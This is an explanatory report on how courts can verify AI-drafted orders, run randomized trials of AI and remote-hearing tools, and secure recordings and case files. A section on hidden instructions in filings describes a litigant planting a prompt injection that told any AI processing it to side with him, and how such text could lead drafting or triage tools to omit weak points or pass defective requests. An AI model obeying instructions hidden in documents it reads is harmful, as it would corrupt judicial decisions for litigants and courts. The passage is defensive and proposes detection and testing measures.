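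The official advice still relies on review. Interim guidance went to all federal judges and court staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after both rulings were withdrawn. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), it recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces and cautions against delegating decisions to AI. The advice is sensible, but it does not specify who should check what, or in which order. The Sedona Conference had published general guidelines for judges, *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), five months before the withdrawals.

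### A verification procedure

A court could require six steps for any order that goes beyond a standard form. They start with the facts, because an order can cite the law correctly and still be about the wrong people.

1. Check the facts against the file. A clerk who did not write the draft copies the parties' names from the docket, then finds the source of every factual statement and notes the document and page beside it. Any statement without a source comes out. In Mississippi this step would have caught the false parties, the four declarations and the claim about the universities. If the source is an AI transcript and the exact words matter, the clerk listens to the recording.

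2. Check quotations against the original. The clerk searches the statute, filing or decision for the exact words, then reads the sentences around them in case the draft has cut off a "not" or an "unless". Ordinary text search is enough for finding the words. Asking a chatbot whether a quotation is genuine is not, because it could invent the confirmation too.

3. Look up every authority in a legal database. The clerk confirms that the case exists, that no later decision has overturned it and that it binds this court. She also reads far enough to see who won and whether the case supports the sentence that cites it. *Cousins* would have failed as soon as she searched for it, but the New Jersey errors would have come to light only when she read the decisions. Both judges' chambers had citation-checking software that itself uses AI, so a person should do the reading.

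4. Compare the reasoning with the parties' arguments. The judge does this personally. Before rereading the draft, she lists the arguments from each side's papers and from the hearing, including facts that a self-represented litigant raised without naming a legal rule. The order should answer each argument or explain why it doesn't need to. She then compares the order with the note she wrote when she decided the case. If the reasons have changed, she should know why.

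5. Sign off before docketing. The clerk and the judge each sign for the checks they did, and the judge signs last. The clerk's office refuses any order without both signatures, and drafts carry a watermark and stay in a separate folder. If somebody changes the text after the sign-off, the changed passages go through the checks again. This is the step that would have stopped both withdrawn rulings. Wingate and Neals each described stronger review in their letters, but neither described a lock of this kind.

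6. Correct errors publicly. The court issues a new order with its real date, lists what was wrong and says whether AI was involved. It rechecks the whole order, not just the errors somebody has reported, and gives the parties a chance to respond. The original stays available, clearly marked as withdrawn. Both judges removed their flawed rulings partly so that self-represented litigants would not cite them, but a large label on every page would deal with that.

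Judges may be reluctant to admit to using AI. In February 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper how he used AI in an election case. The panel was not sure that the interview concerned the case before it, but warned that the public must not think judges outsource their decisions (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026). A judge who reads this might decide to say nothing. A court-wide disclosure rule would help, because judges who disclosed their use of AI would not stand out.

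At two minutes per factual statement, one per quotation and five per authority, a clerk would need almost three hours to check an order with 30 factual statements, 12 quotations and 20 authorities. The judge might spend another half hour on the arguments. If the tool saved three hours of writing, the court has saved no time overall. An order the clerk writes herself also needs to be checked by somebody, but she has already opened most of the sources, whereas nobody may have opened any of the sources in an AI draft.

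The same checks should apply to every order, whether or not AI drafted it. The New Jersey intern didn't disclose using ChatGPT, so no one would have known to apply a procedure reserved for AI drafts. Ordinary slips are also common. Wingate's letter twice gives the wrong year in the number of his case, and a footnote in Grassley's letter to Neals names Wingate as the judge in the New Jersey case.

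A busy eviction or debt court can't spend three hours on each order. It could limit the tool to filling in names, dates and amounts on a form whose wording judges have already approved, and staff could check those entries against the file in a few minutes. A case that needs its own reasons, such as one where the tenant has raised a defense, should get the full procedure. If the court has no time for that, the judge is better off writing a short order herself than signing a long one that nobody has checked.

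Williams criticizes courts for prescribing review without evidence of how well it works, and the objection applies to this procedure too. A court could measure how well its review works by planting errors in practice drafts, as it would to test the people who check its transcripts. The errors would include false quotations, cases described with the opposite outcome, and missing arguments. If clerks find nearly all the false quotations but judges overlook half the missing arguments, the judges need more time with the parties' papers.

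## Running a live trial that can detect harm

A court can test transcription, triage and drafting tools on old cases, where a wrong answer harms nobody. But old cases can't show how judges, lawyers and litigants will behave once they are used to a tool. To learn that, a court has to compare live cases handled with and without the tool. A Utah court has compared remote and in-person hearings this way, assigning family cases to video or the courtroom by case number. The early results show no clear effect on timelines or attendance, but people heard remotely were less likely to feel fairly treated. The trial is a good model for testing AI tools, although most courts have too few cases to run one like it alone.

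### How an accurate tool can still do harm

Suppose a triage tool misses 50 defects in every 1,000 files. In the first month, clerks don't quite trust it and find 40 of the 50. A year later, after seeing it be right thousands of times, they find only 20. The number of defects that get through has tripled, from 10 to 30, but the tool would still score the same on an accuracy test as when the court bought it.

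Lawyers, litigants and judges may adapt too. A company that files thousands of debt claims may learn which wording gets past a checking tool. A defendant who knows that software is listening may stop whispering to his lawyer. A judge with a live transcript may stop taking notes and then have nothing to check it against. These are guesses, but a test on old recordings could not detect any such changes.

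Laboratory experiments show that a tool's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the people using it. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who did not, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

Short experiments also miss habits that take time to form. The law students who checked default judgment requests had 12 cases each, too few to show how a clerk will handle her thousandth. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), most studies of how judges respond to algorithms assume that each judge has a fixed tendency to follow or ignore the advice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026)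 offers recommendations for trials in which the same people use an algorithm repeatedly. At a minimum, a court should run its trial for many months and compare the early months with the later ones.

### The Utah trial

*Litigant Empowerment Through Choice?* (LaGratta, Danser and Greiner, 2024) describes the trial at its halfway point. All four commissioners who hear family cases in Salt Lake County agreed to take part, according to the State Justice Institute's *Evaluating the Impact of Virtual Proceedings in Family Law Matters* (2023). The trial covered divorce and custody cases on a special calendar for self-represented litigants, who could get same-day help from a lawyer at the hearing.

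Clerks had to schedule each hearing as soon as a case reached this calendar, so the researchers used the case number to decide whether the hearing would be remote. Neither the parties nor the staff could choose the number, which made the assignment about as good as random. Each litigant received a notice to appear in person or remotely, and the court held the two kinds of hearing on separate days.

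A court could assign an AI tool in the same way, for instance by using it only in even-numbered cases. The method costs almost nothing, and anyone can check later that a case was in the right group. But staff can predict which group the next case will join, so a clerk who dislikes the tool could hold back a difficult filing until an odd number comes up. The court can prevent this by assigning cases from a random list that stays hidden until staff have registered the case.

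The researchers measured how long cases took to resolve, whether each party appeared, and how long the resolution lasted before someone asked the court to change or enforce it. Courts testing AI should copy the last measure, because a quick order may have to be redone a few months later. The researchers also observed some hearings and asked litigants three questions, including whether the court had treated them fairly that day.

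Attendance was almost identical in the two groups. The person who started the case missed about 30% of hearings in both, and the other party missed 37% in one group and 38% in the other. Cases took an average of 43 weeks to resolve in one group and 49 in the other, a difference LaGratta and colleagues describe as little effect. These averages leave out cases that were still open, so they could change once the slowest cases finish.

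Remote hearings may still affect attendance despite these results. If each group had about 300 people and no-show rates were around 30%, the margin of error on the difference between groups would be about 7 percentage points either way, so a drop from 30% to 25% could easily go undetected.

The full report was due in 2025. That July, Proof Over Precedent's *Evaluating Online and In-Person Family Law Hearings* (2025), a podcast by the researchers' laboratory, described the study as nearly complete. The National Center for State Courts' *How hearing mediums impact family law cases* says the study ended in 2025 and the data are still being analyzed. No final report appears to have come out, so the halfway figures remain the best available.

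The same summary lists higher satisfaction from breakout rooms among the trial's early conclusions, but that finding seems to come from elsewhere. The halfway report mentions breakout rooms only when describing the Indiana study. A court that wants to add breakout rooms should not count the Utah trial as evidence for them.

### What the fairness gap can support

Among litigants who answered the survey, 84% of those heard in person felt the court had treated them fairly, compared with 65% of those heard remotely. About 60 people answered in each group, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.84 × 0.16/60 + 0.65 × 0.35/60), or about 7.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 19-point difference, from roughly 4 to 34 points. A better introduction to each hearing might be enough to address a 4-point gap, but a gap of 34 points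 would be a reason to stop.

The interval accounts only for chance. About a fifth of litigants responded, and some 240 people in each group did not. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but it can't do the same for the people who chose to answer. Suppose that 70% of the in-person litigants who didn't respond felt fairly treated, as did 75% of the remote ones. The overall rate would then be about 73% in both groups.

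The two groups also took the survey in different ways. People in the courtroom used a tablet at the back of the room as they left, while remote litigants got an email afterwards. People may give kinder answers when they are a few yards from the commissioner than when they are at home. A court that repeats the survey should contact everyone by the same method after the hearing and telephone a random sample of those who don't reply.

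Even so, the written comments suggest that at least part of the gap is real. One remote litigant had been on the line for more than an hour and a half without knowing what was going on. Several wanted a chance to speak, and one of them wrote, "Let me be heard."

The trial also casts some doubt on what people say they prefer. In Indiana, which did not assign hearings at random, about three quarters of litigants wanted their next hearing in the same format as their last, whether remote or in person. In Utah, 44% of remote litigants would have preferred to come in person, and 41% of in-person litigants would have preferred video. Indiana's courts had adapted their remote hearings more, which may explain some of the difference. Some people in Indiana may also have ended up in the format that suited them, so their answers are a poor guide to what people who have no choice would prefer.

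### How many cases a trial needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a court can estimate the number of cases it needs in each group with a standard formula:

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ is the rate without the tool and p₂ is the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. Remote hearing policies in California were associated with a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in quick convictions. To detect a fall of that size, say from 14% to 12.5%, a court would need 7.85 × (0.1204 + 0.1094) / 0.015², or about 8,000 cases per group.

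| Change to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Convictions fall from 14% to 12.5% | 8,000 cases |
| Convictions fall from 14% to 11% | 1,900 cases |
| Orders with an error needing correction rise from 32% to 42% | 360 orders |
| Litigants who feel fairly treated fall from 84% to 74% | 260 answers, or 1,300 litigants if a fifth reply |

Small trials tend to miss real effects or exaggerate them. A court with 500 cases in each group would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the 1.5-point fall, so finding no significant change in convictions would be only weak evidence that the tool had no effect. To be significant, the measured difference would have to be at least 4.2 points, almost three times the true effect.

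These numbers apply only if the court assigns each case separately, which isn't always sensible. A judge who sees AI summaries in half her cases may start to look for the same points in the other half, so the groups would become more alike and the trial would understate the effect. Assigning whole courtrooms mostly avoids this problem, but it takes many more cases.

Cases in one courtroom resemble each other because they share a judge, a prosecutor's office and a neighborhood, so each additional case from that courtroom adds less new information. This multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases per courtroom and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 200 cases per courtroom and a correlation of only 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 199 × 0.01, or 2.99. The court would need about 24,000 cases from 120 courtrooms in each group.

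Collecting more cases from the same courtrooms barely reduces the number of courtrooms the trial needs. With 2,000 cases per courtroom instead of 200, it would still need 84 courtrooms per group. A pilot in two courtrooms, one with the tool and one without, can't separate the tool's effect from differences between the judges, however long it runs.

### What a small court can do

Ten courts with 1,600 suitable cases a year each could together run the 8,000-per-group trial in twelve months. They would have to use the same version of the tool, define outcomes in the same way and randomly assign cases within each court, so that differences between courts did not distort the results. Courts have coordinated on simpler studies. In Minnesota, staff in 15 counties recorded the length of nearly 9,000 hearings over four weeks in June 2023, according to *Resources and Practices Time Study* (Minnesota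 State Court Administrator's Office, 2024).

A state that has already decided to introduce a tool everywhere can draw lots to decide which courthouses get it first. With twelve courthouses, two might start every two months. Researchers would compare the courthouses that had the tool with those still waiting in the same month, so a new law or a seasonal rush would affect both groups. If California's counties had drawn lots for when to start their remote hearing policies, researchers could be much more certain about what caused the change in convictions.

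A phased rollout can serve as a trial only if the court leaves enough time between phases to read the results and is prepared to delay the next courthouse. With only twelve courthouses, one unusual courthouse can also distort the comparison.

A single court can run the tool on its current files while staff work as usual, without seeing the output. Two reviewers then examine the cases in which the software and the staff disagreed, without knowing which answer came from which, along with a sample of those in which they agreed. This takes fewer cases because the staff and the software both process each one, and it puts no litigant at risk. But since nobody reacts to the output, the trial can't detect automation bias or any other change in behavior. It is best as a first stage, before a smaller group of staff begins to see the results.

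The other way to manage with fewer cases is to measure an outcome that the tool affects more directly. Many things besides a drafting tool affect whether somebody is convicted or evicted, but the tool directly affects whether an order answers the tenant's defense. In the table, detecting an increase in errors takes 360 orders per group, while detecting a change in convictions takes thousands of cases. The outcome still has to matter, and halving the number of typing errors, for example, doesn't show that orders answer tenants' defenses.

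Whatever the design, the court should decide beforehand how much harm it would accept. Suppose it would tolerate an increase of up to 2 percentage points in the default judgment rate. If the trial finds an increase of 0.9 points with an interval from −1.0 to +2.8, the result isn't statistically significant, but the true increase could still exceed the court's limit. The court needs more cases before it can call the tool safe.

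The court should also set the dates when it will check the results. Testing for harm five times at the usual 5% level as cases accumulate gives about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. The court may accept that risk, because a pause usually does less harm than months of wrong decisions, but it should decide that in advance.

### What time savings leave out

Courts and governments often judge a tool by the staff time it saves. Probation officers in England and Wales use Justice Transcribe to transcribe and summarize meetings with the people they supervise. The tool could save an estimated 450,000 staff hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time*. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, presents it as an example for other public bodies in the case study *Productivity improvement*.

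That figure is a forecast based on assumptions about how many staff will use the tool, how often, and how much time it saves per meeting, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026). The assumptions about use look reasonable. The ministry had counted over 800,000 summarized meetings by 2 June 2026, and its *AI Action Plan Explorer* gives over 1.5 million by 14 September, a rate of about 2.5 million a year. At ten minutes saved per meeting, that would be about 410,000 hours a year.

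The ten-minute saving is less certain. The Ministry of Justice calls it "a broad operational assumption" and warns that it does not account for differences in meetings, users or summary quality. If the true saving is five minutes, the total halves. For the earlier pilot, the ministry reported a 75% cut in note-taking time, but a court would also want to know how long officers spent correcting the notes.

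Staff gave the tool an average of 4.7 out of 5 in more than 63,000 voluntary reviews and reported better records. But time savings and staff ratings don't measure what happens to the people under supervision. A summary that omits a "not" still saves the officer ten minutes, but it may make the person under supervision appear to have broken a condition of release. A trial could check a sample of summaries against the recordings, then compare how often people are warned or returned to prison under officers with the tool and officers without it.

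The tool reached all probation officers between February and March 2026, so no group without it remains for comparison. The ministry is now exploring its use in courts, where it can still compare cases with and without the tool. The courts minister told Parliament in March that decisions on expanding AI transcription would draw on evaluation of efficiency, quality and user experience, according to Parallel Parliament. That evaluation should also cover case outcomes.

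Measuring only time can also make a change look worse than it is. For *The Use of Remote Hearings in Texas State Courts*, Ostrom, Douglas and colleagues (2021) asked 52 judges in eight Texas jurisdictions to log their work for three weeks in April 2021. Remote pretrial hearings took 70 minutes on average, 34% longer than the 52 minutes for in-person ones. The judges blamed technical trouble and poor preparation, but also said fewer people defaulted and more relatives and other parties attended. Some of the extra time was therefore spent hearing people who might otherwise have lost by not turning up.

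The 34% difference is less exact than it looks because it is a plain average across 11 case types, which gives five in-person contract hearings as much weight as 51 property felony hearings. Those five averaged 13 minutes, compared with 58 for remote contract hearings. Without contract cases, the difference falls to 27%. The judges' account of fewer defaults is also hard to confirm because the courts' computer systems did not count hearings or case outcomes.

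A Nevada study that Ostrom and colleagues cite gives some support to the idea that participation made hearings longer. Remote child welfare hearings there took about 39% longer. The report attributes this largely to technology, but technical delays occurred in only 21% of the remote hearings and lasted two minutes on average. That averages less than half a minute per remote hearing, which could explain a 39% increase only if hearings normally lasted about a minute. Fuller discussion, which the study's focus groups described in remote hearings, is a more likely cause.

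Minnesota found no such slowdown. Its hearings averaged 8 minutes in 2023, when most were remote, and 7 minutes in 2019, when nearly all were in person. The two states measured different hearings in different ways, but Minnesota's courts also had two more years of practice with remote hearings. A time study in the first months of using an AI tool may likewise capture temporary difficulties, or careful checking that later declines.

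### Is it fair to assign litigants by chance?

A litigant might reasonably object to her divorce being used as an experiment. She came to court because she had to, she may not understand what she has been assigned to, and a mistake could affect where her children live. A patient can usually refuse to join a medical trial, but a litigant who walks out of court may lose her case.

A court should not assign cases at random when it already has good reason to think that one group will be worse off. For example, it should not withhold certified transcripts from half of its appellants to measure how many lose their appeals, or give half of its urgent protection requests to an untested tool. Random assignment is defensible only when informed people honestly disagree about which method is better and both methods meet the court's minimum standards.

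A court that gives everyone an untested tool without a trial exposes all litigants to the risk and learns little about the tool's effects. Cook County did this with televised bail hearings for more than nine years. Even without a trial, courts treat similar people differently depending on the county or the judge. A lottery is at least an even-handed way to decide who gets a tool first.

Danser and Faith-Slaker (2019) argue in *Moving from Evidence-Light to Evidence-Based Practice* that family law needs more rigorous research, partly because resources are scarce. Money a court spends on a tool that doesn't work can't go to interpreters or advice desks. The argument is strong for spending decisions, but it doesn't justify experimenting with people's rights.

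A court can answer much of the objection through the trial's design. People outside the court should review the plan, including somebody who represents litigants. Every litigant should get a plain notice and a simple way to ask for the ordinary process. Because people who opt out are unlikely to be typical, researchers analyze them as part of their original group, which produces an intention-to-treat estimate. If the trial uncovers a harmful error, the court should contact everyone affected and reopen their cases where the law allows.

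LaGratta and colleagues suggest that litigants should perhaps choose the format of their hearings, since neither format seemed to slow cases down. That makes sense for video, because people have strong, well-informed preferences about it. A court could still learn something by randomizing only the litigants who have no preference. Choice is less useful with a tool that checks files in the clerk's office, because few litigants could judge whether it would help them, so the court owes them evidence of whether it does.

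### What to record from the first day

Early in the pandemic, Legal Aid DC's *Outcomes of Remote Hearings Must Be Studied by Courts* called on courts to start studying results immediately. It cited a Texas court that had entered five default judgments in one day against tenants who did not log in to their Zoom hearings. A court can't find out a year later whether such tenants had no internet access, never saw the notice or decided not to come.

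| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The group each case was assigned to | Researchers can compare the groups as assigned, even if staff ignored the assignment |
| Whether the tool ran, which version, and who saw the output and when | California's records did not show which hearings were remote |
| The tool's original output and the final text or decision | Changes over time in what people accept or correct become visible |
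| Every hearing, with its type, length and result | Texas courts could count cases but not hearings |
| Who was due, who attended, and why others did not | The Utah researchers had to treat every absence as a failure to appear |
| Lawyers, interpreters, custody and support needs | An average can hide harm to one group |
| Applications, adjournments, settlements and defaults | People may drop out before a judge rules on anything |
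| Staff time, including time spent checking and correcting | The tool may move work from one person to another |
| Corrections, appeals and reopened cases for at least a year | Some errors surface only after the case has closed |
| Opt-outs and tool failures | These cases would otherwise disappear from the results |

The court should start collecting everything except the tool's own data several months before launch, so that it knows its normal error and default rates.

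The court should also publish its plan before the first case, including the main outcome, the number of cases and the dates for checking results. Otherwise, a vendor or a project manager who wants the tool to succeed can usually find one measure that improved. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* cites a review of 41 randomized trials of AI in healthcare that criticized a systematic failure to follow the field's reporting standards. Courts have less experience with trials than hospitals do.

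In the first week, someone outside the project should pick 20 closed files and try to establish from the records alone whether the tool was used in each case and what the person using it did next. If this fails for even a few files, the court should fix its records before enrolling more cases.

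## Keeping hearings, recordings and case files secure

To find out whether an AI tool works, a court has to keep recordings, transcripts, the tool's output and a log of who saw that output, and outsiders may want those files too. In 2020 strangers disrupted remote hearings because courts let anyone who could watch also speak and share video. Courts could fix this by changing a few settings. Thefts of stored files have done more harm and are harder to prevent. Hackers had access to sealed files in the US federal courts for years, and attackers in Victoria, Australia, may have reached court recordings from as far back as 2016.

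### Two disrupted hearings

On 5 August 2020, a court in Hillsborough County, Florida, held a bond hearing on Zoom for a 17-year-old accused of hacking the Twitter accounts of celebrities and politicians. The public notice gave the time and meeting number, and the call had no password. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that participants joined muted but could unmute themselves and share video. In less than a minute, a stranger interrupted with live video of himself. Others played loud music, and then someone showed about 15 seconds of pornography. Judge Christopher Nash, who was running the call himself, removed intruders as fast as he could before ending the call.

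The court tried again, this time admitting only officials and news organizations. *Accused Twitter hacker's first court appearance Zoombombed by Bitcoin pranksters* (Wieczner, 2020) reported that the pranksters got back in under names such as "BBC News" and "CNN". Nash ruled on the bond despite the interruptions and announced that future hearings would require a password.

Five weeks later, on 11 September, about 100 people were connected to a federal court hearing on Georgia's voting machines. At least two of them, one using the name "Osama", took over the screen with pornography and footage of the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center, according to Fox News. The court shut the session down during a witness's testimony. The hearing resumed about an hour later with a waiting room, and a staff member took charge of showing exhibits and unmuting speakers.

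Zoom already had settings to stop participants from adding their own sound and video, but the Florida court had evidently not turned them on. The Georgia court could have started the morning with the settings it adopted an hour later. Staffing made things worse in Florida because Nash was trying to follow legal argument and remove intruders at the same time. A host who had rehearsed would probably have locked the microphones before the first interruption.

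Both courts were trying to let the public watch, as people could in a courtroom. Shutting the public out is the quickest way to restore order, and another judge in the same Georgia federal court had already done it. In April 2020 Judge Steve Jones gave out a telephone number so that anyone could listen to a hearing on gun licenses. Hold music and a man who kept talking drowned out the lawyers. After about an hour, Jones ended the public call and said he would send the parties instructions for a private one, the Associated Press reported. The journalists who had been listening without interrupting also lost access.

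A password does little to protect a public hearing, because the court has to give it to anyone who asks. A waiting room has a similar weakness, since staff see only the name a person has typed. The most important change in Georgia was probably that the audience could no longer speak or share a screen. But a lawyer who wanted to object may have had to wait for somebody to unmute her. Courts can avoid that delay by letting the parties control their own microphones and sending the public to a separate, view-only stream.

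### Lapses nobody notices

A view-only stream prevents viewers from interrupting a hearing but not from copying it. In July 2020, solicitors in a London libel trial, *Gubarev v Orbis*, relayed the proceedings by Zoom without the court's permission to people outside the courtroom, some of them abroad. A judge cannot see whether someone in another country is filming the screen with a phone, and so cannot intervene as they could in the public gallery.

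Open microphones are another danger. In an English family case from the same year, *Re C (A Child)*, a remote link stayed open during a break, and participants heard the judge make disparaging remarks to her clerk about the mother. The Court of Appeal sent the case to a different judge. The same fault could let others hear a lawyer advising a client, and any transcription software running at the time would also produce a searchable copy of the advice.

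Someone off camera can also intimidate a witness. In March 2021 a woman in St. Joseph County, Michigan, was testifying by Zoom about an alleged assault when the prosecutor noticed how she behaved before answering and suspected that the defendant was in the same home. Police went to the door and found him there. A court can ask a witness to show the room, but a person can step out of view or listen by phone. A complainant at risk is safer testifying from a room in a court building or support center, with a staff member present.

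All three lapses came to light because somebody noticed them, so they give no idea how common such lapses are.

### What thieves took from court systems

Most documents in the US federal courts' electronic filing system are public, but judges have sealed some to keep them from public view. In August 2025, the judiciary disclosed "escalated cyberattacks" on the system in *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary's Case Management System* (U.S. Courts, 2025). A week later, *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (Bloomberg News, 2025) reported that the attackers had used stolen login details and a weakness in an outdated server, and had searched specifically for sealed records. Investigators found evidence that a Russian state group was responsible. *Cyberattacks on U.S. Courts System Affect White-Collar Criminal Clients* (Black, Campisi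 and Aquino, 2025) reported that the breach exposed the identities of cooperating witnesses and victims.

The courts had discovered an earlier major breach in 2020, but they did not say until May 2025 that they had begun to add multifactor authentication. This basic protection requires a second proof of identity besides a password, which makes a stolen password much less useful.

In Victoria, attackers reached a network that held only audio and video recordings of hearings. Many courts typically kept recordings on it for about 28 days, so investigators first focused on hearings since 1 November 2023. When they examined the devices in individual courtrooms, they found older recordings, including some from April 2016, according to Court Services Victoria's *Cyber Incident Information* (2024). The agency said the dates varied partly with each device's storage capacity. The County Court had so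 many affected hearings that it focused on notifying people in particularly sensitive cases. As of that update, the agency knew of no unauthorized publication.

Hackers also stole old data from Arizona's courts. The attack apparently began when an employee clicked a malicious link in an email, according to Associated Press' *Personal information for over 1 million people stolen in a cyberattack* (2026). Technical staff stopped it on a backup server about two hours after they spotted it on 24 September 2026. By then the hackers had copied information on 1.3 million people with unpaid fines and fees, some of it 30 years old, and nearly 30,000 orders of protection. Greig (2026) reported in *Arizona courts say hackers stole info on more than 1.3 million people* that they also took more than 150,000 reports on foster care cases, including those of 8,000 children now in care. Courts that keep decades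 of records on a single server can lose a large amount of data even when staff respond quickly.

A court's own precautions can't protect files that a supplier holds. In March 2026, an intruder obtained files from C-Track, Thomson Reuters' case management system for courts. The breach affected courts in at least 12 US states, the US Virgin Islands and Canada, and the files may have included sealed information. The company discovered the breach on 30 June and told officials in Montana and Ontario on 23 July, according to Martin (2026), in *US and Canadian court data exposed in Thomson Reuters breach*, so for about four months the affected courts could not warn anyone.

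None of these thefts involved an AI tool, but AI would make similar thefts more damaging. A thief would have to watch 1,000 hours of stolen video to find a particular witness, but could search the transcripts for her name in seconds. The transcript of a five-hour hearing takes up roughly a quarter of a megabyte as plain text, so ten thousand of them would fit on a cheap memory stick.

### Where a vendor keeps the audio and files

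When a court uses cloud software to transcribe a hearing, the audio goes to servers owned by the vendor or another company, which send back the text. Copies of both may remain there, along with error logs, backups and staff corrections. The vendor may also want to train its software on this material. Its employees might then listen to clips to label them. AI models can also sometimes reproduce passages from their training material. If a judge later seals the case, the vendor can delete a file but can't easily remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

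Running the software on the court's own computers avoids some of these problems, but it is not automatically safer, as the federal courts' outdated server shows. The court needs written answers to the same questions wherever the processing happens.

| Question | Term to require | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the data go, and who handles it? | Named countries and subcontractors, with notice before any change | Trace the network traffic from a mock hearing |
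| How long do copies last? | A deletion date that covers audio, text, logs and backups | Ask for the mock hearing back after that date |
| Does the vendor train on the data? | No training on recordings, files or staff corrections | Have an outside auditor inspect the vendor's procedures |
| Who can open the files? | Named roles, multifactor authentication and a log of every access | Compare the log with test visits |
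| When will the court hear of a breach? | Within 72 hours of discovery, even if the details are unclear | Run a drill |
| What happens when the contract ends? | Return of the court's records, then deletion | Rehearse the export before launch |

The vendor's promise not to train on court data is the hardest of its promises to verify from outside, so a court should not rely on that promise alone when sending its most sensitive hearings. Deletion rules should let the court keep its own recordings long enough for appeals and for checking the tool, which it can do without the vendor keeping a copy.

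Sealed files need a technical barrier as well as an instruction to staff. An AI tool should have no access to them by default, and its searches should return only files the user is allowed to open. In September 2025, more than 20 federal trial courts ordered that sealed documents could still be filed electronically but not viewed that way, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). An AI tool that could read the whole filing system would undo that protection.

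### What staff paste into public chatbots

Court staff who use a public chatbot can send confidential material to a company that has no contract with the court. In England and Wales, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises judges and their staff to treat anything they type into such a chatbot as "published to all the world". It also tells them to use work devices, refuse phone apps' requests for access to other information, and report any accidental disclosure of personal data as a data incident.

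The guidance exaggerates slightly when it describes everything typed into a public chatbot as available for answering other users. It also says that switching off the chat history should keep the data out of training, but recommends assuming disclosure even then. This is sensible because a clerk can't check what the company does with the data.

Removing names often doesn't conceal who is involved in a case. A summary that mentions a 14-year-old, a small town and the date of an assault may identify the child to anyone who lives there. Banning tools like ChatGPT doesn't always stop staff from using them, as the New Jersey intern's secret use showed. Staff are more likely to follow the rule if they have an approved tool that does the same job, and more likely to report mistakes if punishment isn't the first thing the court considers.

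### Instructions hidden in a filing

A language model receives its user's instructions and the document it is reading as one continuous text, so it may follow an instruction in the document as if the user had written it. Such an instruction is called a prompt injection, and a litigant can hide it by making the text too small or pale for a person to see.

A plaintiff suing the New York Bariatric Group hid text in a filing that directed any AI processing it to side with him, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his right to file electronically. SC Media describes the case as apparently the first of its kind in a US court, though successful attempts would be less likely to be noticed.

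An instruction hidden in a filing could lead a drafting tool to omit a weak point from its summary, or a triage tool to mark a defective request as complete. The risk is greatest in default judgments, where no opponent is reading the file. Checking the tool's quotations against the filing, as the Los Angeles software does, might not help, because the hidden words are in the filing too. A reviewer would have to open the page to see a blank space where the quotation should be.

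One defense against hidden text is to convert each page to an image and give the tool only the text visible in it. The court can compare this with the text stored in the file and have a person look at any differences. A difference may be innocent, since scanned documents often contain an invisible text layer for searching. The method misses instructions in ordinary print deep in a long document. So the tool should not be able to send, file or change anything by itself, and the person deciding the case should read the documents, as the English guidance requires.

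### Open justice against confidentiality

Courts are public so that people can see how judges use their power, but witnesses, children and informants sometimes need protection from that publicity. In *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)* (2025), Leiserson, a policy specialist, names balancing confidentiality and availability as one of the main challenges after the federal breach.

Better security can make courts harder to use. After the attacks, some federal courts required lawyers to deliver sealed papers by hand. One defense lawyer, Arkady Bukh, said this had raised his practice's costs, Black and colleagues reported. People who read public court records online will also pay part of the cost of protecting sealed ones. The federal judiciary is temporarily raising its online access fees to pay for a potential $800 million upgrade, according to Law360's *PACER Fees Will Rise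 To Fund Cyber Defense Upgrades*.

AI transcription sharpens this conflict. A cheap transcript lets a journalist cover a hearing she couldn't attend and lets a tenant show what the judge said. It also lets a future landlord or employer search for that tenant's name. Many people's privacy used to depend on hardly anyone attending hearings, even though they were open to the public.

Courts can set different rules for watching, copying and searching. They could let anyone watch a public hearing without giving a name. They could provide transcripts on request but keep private individuals' names out of public search engines, and hold back each transcript for a few days so that the parties can ask for a home address to be removed. That delay would be a problem for reporters on deadline, so accredited journalists might get the text immediately if they agree to respect reporting restrictions. Someone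 would then have to decide who counts as a journalist, and the Florida court's attempt to do this from screen names went badly.

### A rehearsal before launch

A court can test most of these protections in an afternoon, with a mock hearing, invented names and a few staff playing strangers.

1. A "stranger" joins as a member of the public and tries to unmute, share a screen, post in the chat and change his name to the judge's. All four attempts should fail. In Florida, pranksters used the chat for racist abuse, and one took the name of another judge.
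2. A trained host removes an intruder who has got in as a participant while the judge carries on. The judge should not have to touch the controls.
3. During a break, a lawyer and client hold a private conversation that includes an unusual phrase. Staff then search for it in the stream, the recording and the AI transcript, where it should not appear.
4. The judge closes the hearing for five minutes to hear a child witness. The public stream should stop, and any recording or transcript of those minutes should go straight to restricted storage.
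5. Staff seal the invented case afterwards and search for its names with an ordinary user's login. They check the AI tool's summaries and search index as well as the case file.
6. Technical staff add a harmless hidden instruction to a test filing and see whether it changes the tool's output.
7. After the deletion date, somebody inspects the courtroom devices and backups directly. Victoria's 28-day figure would have failed this test.

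Software updates can change a setting or add an AI feature, so staff should repeat the relevant tests after each update and before the next public hearing.

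## Fallback procedures and the decision to withdraw a tool

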